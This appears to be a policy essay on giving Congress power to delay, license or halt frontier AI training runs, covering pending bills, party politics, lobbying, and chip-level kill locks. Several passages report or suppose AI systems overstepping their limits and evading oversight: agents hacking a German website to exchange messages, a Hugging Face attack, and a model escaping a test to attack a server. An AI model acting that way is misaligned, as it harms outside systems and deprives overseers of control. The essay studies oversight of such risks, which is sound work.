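chance of harm that the stop would prevent × size of the harm > cost of the stop

A two-week stop for 100,000 chips would cost about $67 million at $2 per chip per hour. In his September essay, Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months a group of AI agents like those in the Hugging Face incident might be able to cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A stop with more than about a 1 in 1,500 chance of preventing $100 billion in damage would pay for itself. This estimate excludes any customers or technical lead the developer loses, and frequent false alarms would increase the total cost.

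Under *Chadha*, committee members cannot themselves order a training run to stop. Congress would have to give that power to executive officials, as some of the pending AI bills do. It could make each order lapse after two weeks unless a court extended it, and require officials to send their reasons to committee leaders of both parties on the day they issue the order. For decisions that can take longer, Congress could take part directly, with a waiting period for ordinary runs and an approval vote for exemptions, as it does for nuclear cooperation agreements.

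A quick stop is also easy to abuse. An administration could halt a critic's training run on thin evidence and leave a friendly company alone, and even a two-week delay might decide which company released its model first. The time limit and the written reasons would help, but only if judges ruled within days. But too many safeguards get in the way of justified stops. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates attacked a leaked draft bill from Anthropic in October 2026 because they thought it would make a dangerous model harder to stop.

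Officials also need to learn of an emergency before they can use the power. In May 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked into a German website and used it to exchange messages. The public heard about it on 4 September, and Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. The power would need to come with a duty to report such incidents within hours.

### The lead over foreign rivals

The main objection to delay is that competitors in other countries will not wait. If US developers have to stop while a committee reads reports, a Chinese company could catch up, and the most capable models would then come from a country where Congress has no influence.

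Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, reply that slowing US companies would also slow Chinese ones. The American models whose outputs Chinese developers could train on would be less capable, and the methods and models they could steal would be less advanced. The United States also has far more hardware than China. Since 2022, about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Amodei, whose company competes with the Chinese developers, believes that a coordinated slowdown could preserve the American lead.

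Kaplan's figures weaken the part of this reply that depends on hardware. If a developer can build a leading model with fewer than 10^26 operations, a tenth of the world's chips is more than enough to build many such models, and a secret project is easier to hide. The point about copying is stronger, but it applies only while Chinese developers are behind and depend on American work.

How much a delay matters also depends on its length. A 30-day wait that overlaps with preparation barely slows a developer, and a two-week emergency stop should be rare. An approval rule in a divided Congress could hold up every large American run for a year or more, and a rival only months behind could use that time to take the lead.

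## Party control and lobbying

Even with enough time to decide, legislators might approve a dangerous training run because a president from their party wants it, or block a safe one to please a donor who owns a rival company. The case for giving a committee power over AI training assumes that its members will judge the executive independently.

James Madison expected members of Congress to defend its powers because their own importance depended on them. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote in 1788. "Separation of Parties, Not Powers" (2006), by the law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes, argues that political parties soon upset this plan. Members want to win re-election and see their party's policies become law, and neither aim requires a strong Congress. Members of the president's party usually gain when the president succeeds, while members of the other party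 gain when the president fails. NYU Law's *A Theory of Government Reenvisioned* describes the paper's central claim as being that government runs more on competition between parties than on competition between branches.

If this is right, the same committee will behave differently after each election. Its majority has little reason to resist the president under unified government, when one party holds the White House and Congress, but a strong reason under divided government, when it may resist even sensible decisions.

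In *Intraparty Conflict and the Separation of Powers*, Elinson (2023) objects that this theory underestimates conflict within parties. A Republican committee chair, for example, wrote the AI OVERWATCH Act to restrict a Republican administration's chip sales. The three committee members who did not vote for it were all Republicans, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee*, but most Republicans on the committee voted for it despite David Sacks's objections. However, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise had not taken a position, and a bill rarely reaches the floor without the leadership's support.

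### How often Congress investigates presidents

No committee has voted on a frontier training run, so the nearest evidence comes from congressional investigations of the executive branch. In 1991 the political scientist David Mayhew found that divided government did not lead to more high-profile investigations. David Parker, who wrote Big Sky Politics' *Divided government matters* (2010), and Matthew Dull challenged this finding. They recorded the number, length and published pages of investigations from 1947 to 2004. LegBranch's *Bergdahl, Benghazi, and Beyond* (2014) reports that, in their data, divided government brought more and longer investigations in the House but not in the Senate. Congress also investigated popular presidents less.

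*Rooting Out Waste, Fraud, and Abuse* (Parker and Dull 2013) found that divided government increased investigations most in the most partisan House committees. Committees whose laws gave agencies broad discretion also investigated more. An agency that licensed AI training would have broad discretion, so its committee would probably investigate often, but mainly when the other party held the White House.

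Douglas Kriner and Eric Schickler, writing for Good Authority in 2017, counted nearly 12,000 days of investigative hearings between 1898 and 2014. They found that divided government affected investigations most when the parties were far apart, as they were in the early twentieth century and are again today. From the late 1930s to the 1970s, chairs often investigated presidents of their own party. J. William Fulbright, a Democrat who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, questioned President Johnson's conduct of the Vietnam War.

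MacDonald and McGrath (2016), in *Retrospective Congressional Oversight and the Dynamics of Legislative Influence over the Bureaucracy*, estimated the size of the effect from oversight hearings between 1947 and 2010. They compared chambers facing an opposition president with chambers whose majority had shared the president's party for some time. Their model gives a coefficient of 0.38, which converts to a ratio of hearing days:

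e^0.38 = 1.46, or about 46 per cent more days

MacDonald and McGrath also found about 85 extra days of hearings a year when one party had just gained control of both the White House and a chamber. The increase was larger if the other party had held the presidency for a long time. They argue that committees use these hearings to reverse the previous president's policies with the new president's help. A committee that holds many hearings is therefore not necessarily checking the current president.

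Much of Congress's oversight in 2025 went into political disputes or the previous administration's actions, according to *7 Ways Congress Should Sharpen Its Oversight in 2026* (2026), from the watchdog group POGO. The House Oversight Committee's *Oversight End of Year 2025* (2025), for example, prominently features an investigation of former president Biden's health and use of an autopen, a machine that copies signatures. A committee on AI could similarly spend its time on training runs that the last president had allowed, while the current president's favoured developers trained undisturbed.

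*How partisan and policy dynamics shape congressional oversight in the post-Trump era* (Reynolds and Maehr, 2023) compared two periods when Democrats controlled the House, first under President Trump and then under President Biden.

| House committees' oversight of the executive | 2019–20, divided | 2021–22, unified |
|---|---|---|
| Hearings | 405 | 323 |
| Share of all hearings | 22% | 19% |
| Share of all letters | 63% | 32% |

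The committees also sent about three times as many oversight letters in the first period. Part of that difference is due to the pandemic, because committees that could not meet in 2020 wrote letters instead. But over 30 per cent of the oversight letters in 2021 came from the committee investigating the attack on the Capitol, whose work mostly concerned Trump, so scrutiny of the sitting president probably fell by more than the totals show.

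Elections may make legislators more likely to investigate a president of the other party. State legislatures chose US senators until 1913, when the Seventeenth Amendment gave the choice to voters. *Congressional Investigations and the Electoral Connection* (Lowande and Peck, 2015) compares the Senate before and after the change, using investigations from 1791 to 1926. Once voters elected them, senators became substantially more likely to investigate a president of the other party.

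The evidence supports Levinson and Pildes's view that Congress investigates the executive less under unified government, though it does not stop. Party loyalty would probably have a stronger effect on a vote to block a training run that the president had publicly supported, because such a vote would embarrass the administration much more than a hearing would.

### The intelligence committees in 2017 and 2018

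In early 2017, the House and Senate intelligence committees began investigating Russian interference in the 2016 election and possible links to Trump's campaign. Republicans controlled both committees and the White House. Both committees handled secret material that outsiders could not check.

On 21 March 2017 Devin Nunes, who chaired the House committee, went to the White House grounds to read intelligence reports. The next day he told reporters, and then Trump, that US agencies had incidentally collected communications of Trump's associates. He did this without first telling Adam Schiff, the committee's ranking member. Nunes gave up leadership of the inquiry in April while the House Ethics Committee examined whether he had revealed classified information. The Ethics Committee cleared him in December.

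In January 2018 the committee's Republicans voted to release their memo accusing the FBI of misleading the court that had approved surveillance of Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser. They voted against releasing the Democrats' reply alongside it, and the public saw a redacted version three weeks after the memo. In March the Republicans ended the inquiry and adopted a report that found no evidence of collusion. Every Democrat opposed the report, complaining that the committee had not questioned some important witnesses or forced reluctant ones to answer.

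The Senate committee's inquiry started slowly. Kriner and Schickler complained in 2017 that until recently it had no full-time staff. But the committee's Republican chair, Richard Burr, and Democratic vice chair, Mark Warner, kept the two parties working together. Committee staff interviewed more than 200 witnesses, and the committee published five volumes between July 2019 and August 2020. In the last volume, which it approved by 14 votes to 1, the committee found that Trump's campaign chairman had shared internal information with a man it identified as a Russian intelligence officer. Members of the two parties added separate statements about whether this amounted to collusion.

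The Senate committee's rules helped its two parties work together. The majority has only one more seat than the minority, and the vice chair presides when the chair is away. In the House committee, Republicans had 13 seats and Democrats nine. Still, the House committee had worked well across party lines a few years earlier under similar rules, so the leaders' personalities must explain part of the difference.

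The Senate inquiry took more than three years, far too long for a decision on a training run. The House committee's example suggests that a faster AI committee could produce two contradictory accounts of the same secret safety tests, and outsiders would not know which to believe.

### Voting rules for a training veto

A committee's voting rule determines how much party control matters. The table assumes a committee of 18, with ten members from the majority party and eight from the minority, the usual split on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The majority belongs to the president's party under unified government and to the opposition under divided government.

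| Rule | Who can approve a run under unified government | Who can approve a run under divided government | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | President's party alone | Opposition alone | The majority party |
| Chair alone decides | One ally of the president | One opponent of the president | The chair |
| Chair and ranking member must both approve | Both parties' leaders together | Both parties' leaders together | Either leader, by not answering |
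| Chair or ranking member can object | Nobody needs to; the run starts if neither objects | Nobody needs to; the run starts if neither objects | Either leader, by objecting |
| Two-thirds vote to approve | President's party with two opposition votes | Opposition with two votes from the president's party | Any seven members |

A majority vote fails as a check when the president's party controls the committee, because the president's allies can approve any training run the White House wants. Letting the chair decide alone is worse, since the president has to persuade only one person. Under divided government, both rules let the opposition refuse runs by companies close to the president and approve runs by its own supporters.

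Requiring the consent of both leaders prevents this, but it lets each of them withhold consent to win concessions on other issues. From February to December 2023 Senator Tommy Tuberville, an Alabama Republican, held up more than 400 senior military promotions to protest against a Pentagon policy of paying travel costs for troops who went to another state for an abortion. The officers had no control over that policy. Tuberville gave way without changing it, but some top military posts had gone months without confirmed leaders.

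A ranking member could hold up a training run to get money for their home state. Idle chips could cost the developer tens of millions of dollars a week, giving it a strong reason to lobby for whatever the member wanted. The danger is greatest when both committee leaders must approve a run, because either one can block it by ignoring the request. If a leader must instead object to block a run, the law can at least require a written reason related to safety.

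A two-thirds rule is harder to exploit. The majority needs two minority votes and can seek them from any of the minority's eight members, so no single member can hold up a run. The minority party can still make demands if it votes as a bloc. The two-thirds requirement also has to apply to approving a run. If the committee needed two thirds to stop one, seven members of the president's party could protect every run the president favoured.

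A two-thirds requirement is therefore the best of the five rules for a committee that judges exceptions to a published safety standard. In the United States, it could govern only decisions that stop short of a binding veto, such as whether to recommend a resolution of approval to the full chamber. It might not last, because each chamber can change its own rules. The Senate once needed 60 votes to end debate on nominees. A Democratic majority removed that requirement for most posts in 2013, and a Republican majority removed it for the Supreme Court in 2017.

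### The removal of the GAIN AI Act

Companies can also try to influence the people who hold a veto. In October 2025 the Senate passed its annual defence bill, including the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American chip buyers priority over Chinese ones. Nvidia objected that the Act would solve a problem that did not exist, because the company never deprived American customers of chips.

On 3 December 2025 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which opposed the Act, met Trump and Republican members of the Senate Banking Committee in Washington. The final text of the defence bill came out a few days later without the Act, and on 8 December Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. Khawam attributes the Act's removal to lobbying by both the White House and Nvidia, but it is unclear whether Nvidia could have achieved it alone. Even without Nvidia's lobbying,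 Republican leaders had good reason to drop a measure that their own president opposed.

The industry was divided over chip exports. Chipmakers profit from sales to China, as Khawam points out, while American AI developers compete with the Chinese companies that would use the chips. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared such sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". A veto over training would give the two groups more reason to oppose it together, because developers would face delays and chipmakers could lose sales at home. A developer that was ahead might still support a veto that slowed its rivals.

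### The January 2026 influencer campaign

A few days before the House Foreign Affairs Committee considered the AI OVERWATCH Act, about a dozen conservative influencers attacked the bill on social media over two days. They included Laura Loomer and Brad Parscale, a former manager of Trump's 2020 campaign. Their posts shared phrases, and two contained the same typo, a lower-case L instead of the capital I in "AI". Some falsely said the bill would let Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, "greenlight" chip sales to China. The bill would let Congress block sales but not approve them.

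According to Khawam, the publication Model Republic documented the pattern and found that several of the accounts had ties to Influenceable, a public relations firm that had previously run undisclosed paid political campaigns. The shared typing error is good evidence that some of the influencers copied from a common source.

No one has proven who paid, if anyone did. Brian Mast, the bill's sponsor, publicly accused Huang and his "paid minions". Axios reported that Warren Davidson, another Republican on the committee, blamed foreign governments and corporate lobbyists. Nvidia had a motive, since Huang had openly opposed the bill and the company stood to lose billions of dollars. But Model Republic did not name a funder, and Nvidia has not confirmed any connection.

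The bill's supporters also lobbied. Americans for Responsible Innovation gave Republican members a fact sheet answering the main criticisms. The committee approved the bill almost unanimously, so the influencers had little visible effect on the vote. They may have been trying to sway party leaders, who decide which bills reach the floor and have more reason to worry about the president's supporters.

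### Campaign money

AI companies and their investors have also put large sums into elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Super PACs can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future's main backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The group supports a single set of national AI rules in place of state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state law on frontier AI safety and was running for Congress.

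Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Meta set aside about $65 million for state elections. Nobody has shown that this money changed a legislator's vote on AI.

The closest precedent comes from cryptocurrency. In 2024, super PACs funded by that industry spent about $40 million to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, and he lost. Ohio had been moving towards the Republicans for years, so he might have lost anyway, but other members could see the risk of opposing the industry. Andreessen Horowitz was among the main donors then as well.

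A committee with power over training would concentrate this pressure on fewer people:

$125 million ÷ 535 members of Congress = about $234,000 each

$125 million ÷ 18 committee members = about $6.9 million each

The second sum is well above what most winning House candidates spend on a campaign. Donors could also try to influence who joins the committee. A two-thirds rule gives some protection, because a developer seeking approval has to win over 12 members from both parties. If a single leader can object, however, a company needs to persuade only that person to stop a competitor's training run. The law could require members to disclose every contact with a developer or its rivals while a decision is pending, and to step aside if they own shares in any of them.

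### What party conflict can expose

Hostility between parties also has benefits. Members who want to damage a president will look for misconduct that the president's allies would rather ignore. The 2018 Republican memo on Carter Page, for example, was partisan and incomplete, but it drew attention to a real abuse. Democrats had defended the FBI, but in December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the bureau's applications to the surveillance court. Many Republicans believed that political bias had caused the FBI to open its investigation, but he found no documentary evidence of this.

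When one party controls both Congress and the presidency, committee oversight works only if the minority can get information. A 1928 law requires an agency to answer a request from any seven members of the House Oversight Committee or any five members of its Senate counterpart. It is unclear whether members can enforce the law in court. A federal appeals court let one such case proceed in 2020, but the members later dropped it and the Supreme Court vacated the ruling. Rapallo (2026) argues that Democrats debating how to resist Trump in 2025 paid too little attention to the specific investigative tools they had as the minority. Germany goes further, since a quarter of the Bundestag's members can demand a full committee of inquiry.

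An AI law could copy the 1928 rule and let, for example, five members of a committee obtain a developer's safety reports, with a clear right to sue. A majority loyal to the president could then no longer keep the reports from the opposition, though this would not stop a training run. The minority might use the reports unfairly, but that seems a smaller risk than letting one party judge its own president's AI projects in secret.

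### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats won majorities in the House and the Senate on 3 November 2026, according to *Balance of power latest* (Miller, 2026). When the new Congress meets in January 2027, they will take over the committee chairs and, on many committees, the power to issue subpoenas without Republican votes. If past patterns hold, the administration will face considerably more hearings. Its private dealings with AI companies are an obvious subject, including the limited launch of GPT-5.6 and the secret safety measures the administration worked on in August.

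Committees are likely to question AI companies too. Before the election, King & Spalding's *Where Do We Go From Here?* (2026) predicted that a Democratic House would investigate both the administration and the private sector, and that agencies would resist requests for documents. Companies have fewer legal grounds than the White House to refuse a subpoena, so committees may learn more about the government's requests to developers from the developers themselves than from officials.

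Gregory Meeks is now in line to chair the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The administration overrode his holds on arms sales when he was ranking member. As chair, he could send a resolution of disapproval to the floor, which he could not do before. If the defence bill gives Congress a similar power over chip exports, he could do the same for those. Trump could still veto such resolutions.

The elections did not give any committee power over private training, and doing so would still take a new law. Democrats drafting that law in 2027 may be tempted to let the committee's majority decide, because they will be the majority. But if a Democrat wins the presidency in November 2028, the same committee could be judging training runs that its own party's president supports.

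## Adding Congress to the pending AI bills

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and every bill that has not become law by then expires. Members who want to regulate frontier AI will have to reintroduce their proposals, and they could then change who decides whether to stop or restrict a model. Most of the pending bills would give that power over dangerous models to a government official, while Congress would usually either receive a copy of the decision or have no stated role.

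### Who could stop what

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) in September 2025. It would require developers to take part in an Energy Department testing programme before releasing an advanced model. Representative Jay Obernolte's July 2026 bill, the *FRONTIER Act*, would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's training as well as its release.

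Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced their AI Kill Switch Act the same month, days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. It would require developers to keep the technical means to shut down their systems, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). The SAFE AI Act, still an outline by two Democrats and a Republican, would combine safety rules with "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar goes furthest. It would ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across domains or could destroy humanity, and pause other advanced AI development,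 as Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes.

| Bill | Who can stop what | For how long | What Congress keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | The law itself bars release by developers that refuse testing | Until the developer takes part | Approval of any new definition of advanced AI; renewal of the programme after seven years |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Commerce secretary can suspend training, release or internal use | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | A copy of each order within three days; a report every six months |
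| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland security secretary can order a slowdown or shutdown | No limit in the sponsors' summary | No role in the sponsors' summary |
| SAFE AI Act outline | Emergency power over models that pose a serious and immediate danger; the announcement names no official | No limit in the announcement | No role in the announcement |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | The law itself bans superintelligence and pauses advanced development | The pause lasts until a new department issues safety rules | No role in Roll Call's account |

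Senator Adam Schiff added another bill, the MONITOR Act, on 3 December. According to the announcement carried by Targeted News Service, it would provide oversight of the most advanced and dangerous AI development. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had already praised the idea of putting independent monitors inside AI companies and called for a law requiring every company to accept them. Monitors could warn officials and members of Congress early, but someone else would need the power to act on their warnings.

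Only two of the bills in the table clearly reach training. S. 2938 covers a developer once it takes steps to start a training run, and requires it to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. The developer can still finish the run and release a model that tests badly, because the ban depends on whether it takes part in testing, not on the results. The measures listed in the Kill Switch Act, such as cutting off users and suspending operations, mostly concern models already in use.

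Sanders and Casar's pause would stop training without a decision by any official. Later, developers would have to submit plans to a new Department of Artificial Intelligence before development and get its approval before public release. The department's rules would end the pause, so a president who wanted it to end quickly could appoint a secretary who would write weak rules. The Senate could refuse to confirm that secretary, which would give it some influence over when the pause ended.

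The penalties also need to be large compared with the cost of obeying. At $2 per chip per hour, 100,000 idle chips cost $4.8 million a day and a million cost $48 million. A developer that ignored a shutdown order under the Kill Switch Act would face up to $20 million a day, less than the cost of leaving a million chips idle. The FRONTIER Act's civil penalty is lower, at $10 million a day, but anyone who willfully breaks an order could go to prison for up to ten years. For the richest developers, the prison term is probably the stronger deterrent.

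### Who can move the threshold

Congress's strongest role in these bills is approving changes to S. 2938's definition of the AI systems it covers, which are those trained with more than 10^26 operations. The energy secretary can propose a different definition, but it takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it. The REINS Act has the same approval rule, but S. 2938 applies it only to this definition and doesn't guarantee a vote, so 41 senators could keep the old definition by refusing to end debate.

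The clause protects developers from a secretary who wants to regulate more of them, but it would also stop a secretary from adapting the law quickly. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026. The energy secretary could not have extended the tests to those models without a new law.

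The FRONTIER Act starts at the same figure and lets an under secretary of commerce raise it by regulation, but not lower it. The commerce secretary would appoint this official without Senate confirmation. The official could therefore exempt models from the law, while covering more of them would take an Act of Congress. If the purpose of involving Congress is to guard against lax regulation, it would be better to let the agency lower the threshold after a waiting period and require a joint resolution of approval to raise it.

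S. 2938 ends its testing programme after seven years unless Congress renews it, which gives Congress a second decision on the programme. But the bill does not explicitly end the ban on releasing models without taking part, so a developer could then face a duty to join a programme that no longer existed. A court would probably treat the duty as over, but Congress could avoid the dispute by giving the programme and the ban the same end date.

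### Notice of stop orders

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed procedure. The secretary can issue a provisional order after a preliminary judgement that a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident such as a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. The developer first gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time.

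A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, at which the secretary must justify the order. The secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. A final order requires a full written finding and lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew a final order any number of times, each time with a new finding based on the facts at the time.

Courts cannot review a provisional order until a final one replaces it, except on constitutional claims. A training run of 10^26 operations takes about 29 days on 100,000 chips, so a 45-day provisional order could more than double its length before a judge saw the evidence. If the developer found no other use for the chips, the delay would cost it $216 million at $2 per chip per hour.

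Within three days of each order, the secretary must send a copy with the reasons and any technical assessment to four committees: Senate Commerce, House Energy and Commerce, and the Judiciary Committee of each chamber. The committees can hold hearings or propose a bill, but the order stands even if they object. The list leaves out the intelligence committees, although an order may come with a classified annex about a foreign theft or a cyberweapon.

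A larger gap appears when the secretary does not issue an order. The biggest developers would have to hire licensed outside verifiers, who must report an imminent catastrophic risk to the secretary within 72 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. If the secretary receives such a report and does nothing, section 8, which governs the orders, does not require anyone to notify Congress. One added sentence could send the verifier's report to the same committees and require the secretary to explain in writing any refusal to act. This change would not create a veto, and it would matter most when the president wanted a risky training run to continue.

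Section 8 would also bar any federal official, "including the President", from limiting a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through the bill's procedure, and would let a developer sue over any attempt to bypass it. A president could try to avoid this by giving another reason, such as export control. The section would also do little about informal pressure, because a company that complies with a private request has no order to challenge and may not want to sue an administration it hopes to sell to.

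### Overrides of executive restrictions

Congress may also want the power to lift restrictions that the executive has placed on a model. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls for limits on such restrictions, including disclosure, access to courts and "even potential congressional override". The article argues that the administration had in effect begun to license models without a law. Its evidence includes the June export controls on Anthropic's models, the limited launch of GPT-5.6 two weeks later, and the voluntary framework, which the administration reportedly finished in August but did not publish.

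Legislators can use a veto over training to stop a developer the executive would allow to proceed, and an override to let one proceed when the executive wants it to stop. The two powers guard against different abuses. An override is meant to check a president who blocks a critic's model while approving a friend's, or who, in the Center for American Progress's example, gives only one party's national committee early access before an election.

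Congress has used a lawful override of this kind. Under a 1982 law, Nevada could object to a nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain, and its objection would stand unless Congress passed a joint resolution within 90 days of session. Nevada objected in April 2002. The House voted 306 to 117 to override the objection, the Senate agreed, and President Bush signed the resolution on 23 July. But Bush wanted the store, so Congress had the president's support when it overruled the state.

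Overruling the president is much harder. In February 2019 President Trump declared a national emergency to pay for a border wall. Both chambers passed a joint resolution to end the emergency, and Trump vetoed it. The House voted 248 to 181 to override the veto, 38 votes short of two thirds. A president who had restricted an AI model would presumably also veto a resolution to release it.

Congress could avoid the veto by making restrictions expire unless it renews them. Either chamber could then end a restriction by doing nothing, which would in practice give each chamber a veto in the developer's favour. However, a restriction on a dangerous model could lapse because Congress is in recess or because a company has persuaded a few leaders not to hold a vote. A court is better suited than Congress to provide a quick remedy against an unfair order, since a judge can examine evidence about one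 company and rule within days. Congress should add a deadline that no official can extend alone.

The Center for American Progress wants its limits to apply "regardless of the authority used". This matters because an expiry date on the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would not limit export controls, which the administration used in June.

### An illustrative arrangement

The following arrangement is an illustration, built from parts that governments have already used. A compute threshold stands in for whichever trigger Congress prefers.

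| Step | Rule in the illustration | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | No company or federal agency may start a run above the threshold without a licence | Reactor licences |
| Licence | A commission of five applies a published safety standard, with at most three members from one party | Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| Notice | The commission sends each application to a joint committee with equal numbers from both parties | Notice of arms sales |
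| Wait | Training cannot start for 30 days, or 60 if the chair or the senior member of the other party objects | Arms sales; pauses in government contracts |
| Vote | Congress can block an ordinary run by joint resolution; an exemption from the standard needs a joint resolution of approval | Nuclear cooperation agreements |
| Stop order | The commission's chair can halt a run at once; the order lapses after 45 days unless Congress renews it | State emergency laws |

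**The longer wait is the step most open to legal challenge.** It would let one member of Congress double a company's delay, a power that resembles the second airport board's ability to choose which decisions had to wait. Congress could cap the extension at 30 days and let the commission end it early with written reasons, which would bring the rule closer to the contract pauses that appeals courts have upheld. Making every run wait 60 days would be legally safest, but it would also delay harmless runs.

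If Congress renewed a stop order against a named company, the company might argue that the resolution is a bill of attainder. A safer resolution would extend the commission's power to keep the order in force, so that the commission would still have to justify the order in court.

Michigan's pandemic emergency shows how an executive can get around an expiry date. Under a 1976 law, a state emergency ended after 28 days unless the legislature extended it. Legislators extended the pandemic emergency to 30 April 2020, then refused to extend it again. Governor Gretchen Whitmer ended that emergency and declared a new one the same day. Five months later, in October, the state's supreme court ruled that she had lacked authority under that law since 30 April. To prevent this, an AI law should adopt the FRONTIER Act's ban on a second provisional order based on the same facts.

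### A company's ordinary run

Suppose a developer with 100,000 chips applies for a licence on 1 March, and the commission notifies the joint committee on 3 March. If the commission finds that the plan meets the published standard and neither leader objects, the 29-day training run can start on 2 April.

If the committee's senior minority member objects on 20 March because the developer has not tested its last model for hacking ability, the start moves to 2 May. During the extra month, committee staff can question the developer and the commission, and the commission can add a test to the licence. The delay could cost a developer with idle chips up to $144 million, though one that applied before its data centre was ready might lose no time.

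The objector will very rarely stop the run. The president appointed the commissioners and will probably veto a resolution against their decision, and 34 senators can sustain the veto. For ordinary runs, Congress gets information, a delay and perhaps better licence conditions. But a run that needs an exemption from the standard cannot start until both chambers vote for it.

### A secret run ordered by a president

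If the president ordered the Energy Department to use one of its own supercomputers to train a model for cyberattacks, and to tell nobody in Congress, the FRONTIER Act would offer little protection. The act's orders apply to frontier developers, its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity, and the commerce secretary would have to act against the president's project.

In the illustrative arrangement, the ban covers federal agencies, so an agency's unlicensed run would be illegal. Congress would also ban spending on unlicensed training, which would give contracting and payment officials a legal reason to refuse. The president could pressure the commission, as Trump did to the reactor regulator in June 2025 when he dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of its members. The commission would still have to notify the joint committee of any licence it granted. For a classified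 run, the notice could go to the committee's two leaders and a few cleared experts.

A president willing to break the law would not apply to the committee, which would then depend on someone inside the project to report it. Intelligence employees can already take urgent complaints to the intelligence committees, but the legal route goes through executive branch officials. In 2019 one of those officials, the acting director of national intelligence, initially withheld a complaint about Trump's call with Ukraine's president. An AI law should let employees and contractors go straight to the joint committee and protect them from dismissal and prosecution for doing so.

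The president's lawyers could also argue that Congress cannot regulate a military project in this way. Congress would have a good answer, since the Constitution gives it power over military spending and over rules for the armed forces, but a court might not rule in time. El Capitan could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 66 days. The law should therefore also forbid agencies from using an unlicensed model, so that officials could still refuse to use the model after it had been trained.

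### A run that turns dangerous midway

In the third case, a model halfway through a licensed training run breaks out of a test and attacks an outside server. The developer reports this within hours, and the commission's chair orders a stop. The developer saves a copy of the model and halts training. As in the FRONTIER Act, the order also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so the developer cannot continue under another name.

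The joint committee receives the order and the evidence the next day. Over the following weeks, the commission can begin ordinary proceedings to suspend or revoke the licence, with a hearing and a right of appeal. The emergency order's expiry matters only if those proceedings are unfinished by day 45, when the run can resume unless Congress votes. A guaranteed vote in both chambers would make an accidental lapse less likely. If an order were issued just before the August recess, leaders would still have to call members back or let it lapse.

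Congress has less control if the commission's chair ignores the attack because the president wants the model finished. Overruling the chair would take a new law and probably a two-thirds vote in both chambers. A better safeguard would be a condition in every licence that automatically suspends the licence when a model fails specified tests. Independent evaluators could run the tests, but the commission would have to supervise them because courts limit how much regulatory power Congress can give private bodies.

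The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. If a run were stopped halfway, before reaching that figure, the developer could argue that the secretary had no power over it yet. A court would probably reject the argument, since the bill covers developers that have "initiated" training and lets the secretary suspend "development". Adding "or is being trained" to the definition would settle the question.

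### Chips that need several signatures

Each of these cases depends on a developer or an official obeying the law. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim, Haydn Belfield and colleagues discussed a technical alternative that would require several parties to consent before chips could carry out a risky training run. The idea resembles the code locks that Kennedy ordered for nuclear weapons in Europe.

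In one version, each chip holds a permit for a fixed number of operations and stops when it has used them up. To issue more, the key holders sign a new permit, and the chip checks the signatures. If *n* people hold keys and *k* must sign, then *n* − *k* + 1 of them can block a run by refusing. With five holders and four required signatures, any two can block it. Weekly permits would also let them stop a run midway. At 40 per cent of full speed, 100,000 chips perform in a week:

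100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 604,800 seconds = about 2.4 × 10^25 operations

The holders would therefore have to sign about five times during a run of 10^26 operations, and training would stop within seven days of a refusal.

Most of the components exist separately. Data-centre chips already check signatures on their own control software, and some can prove to a distant computer which software they are running. Intel has sold server processors with features that customers unlock by buying a licence. Firms that store cryptocurrency routinely require several signatures before they move money. No major chipmaker has publicly announced a chip that combines these functions to control large training runs.

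Making the lock reliable is hard. A chip processes only its own share of the work, so it cannot easily distinguish a frontier training run from thousands of small jobs for customers. The chip's owner has months of physical access in which to tamper with the lock, and a flaw in it could let an attacker shut down computing at hospitals and banks as well as at the developer. In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, cited a similar risk when he wrote that the company's chips have no kill switches and should not have them.

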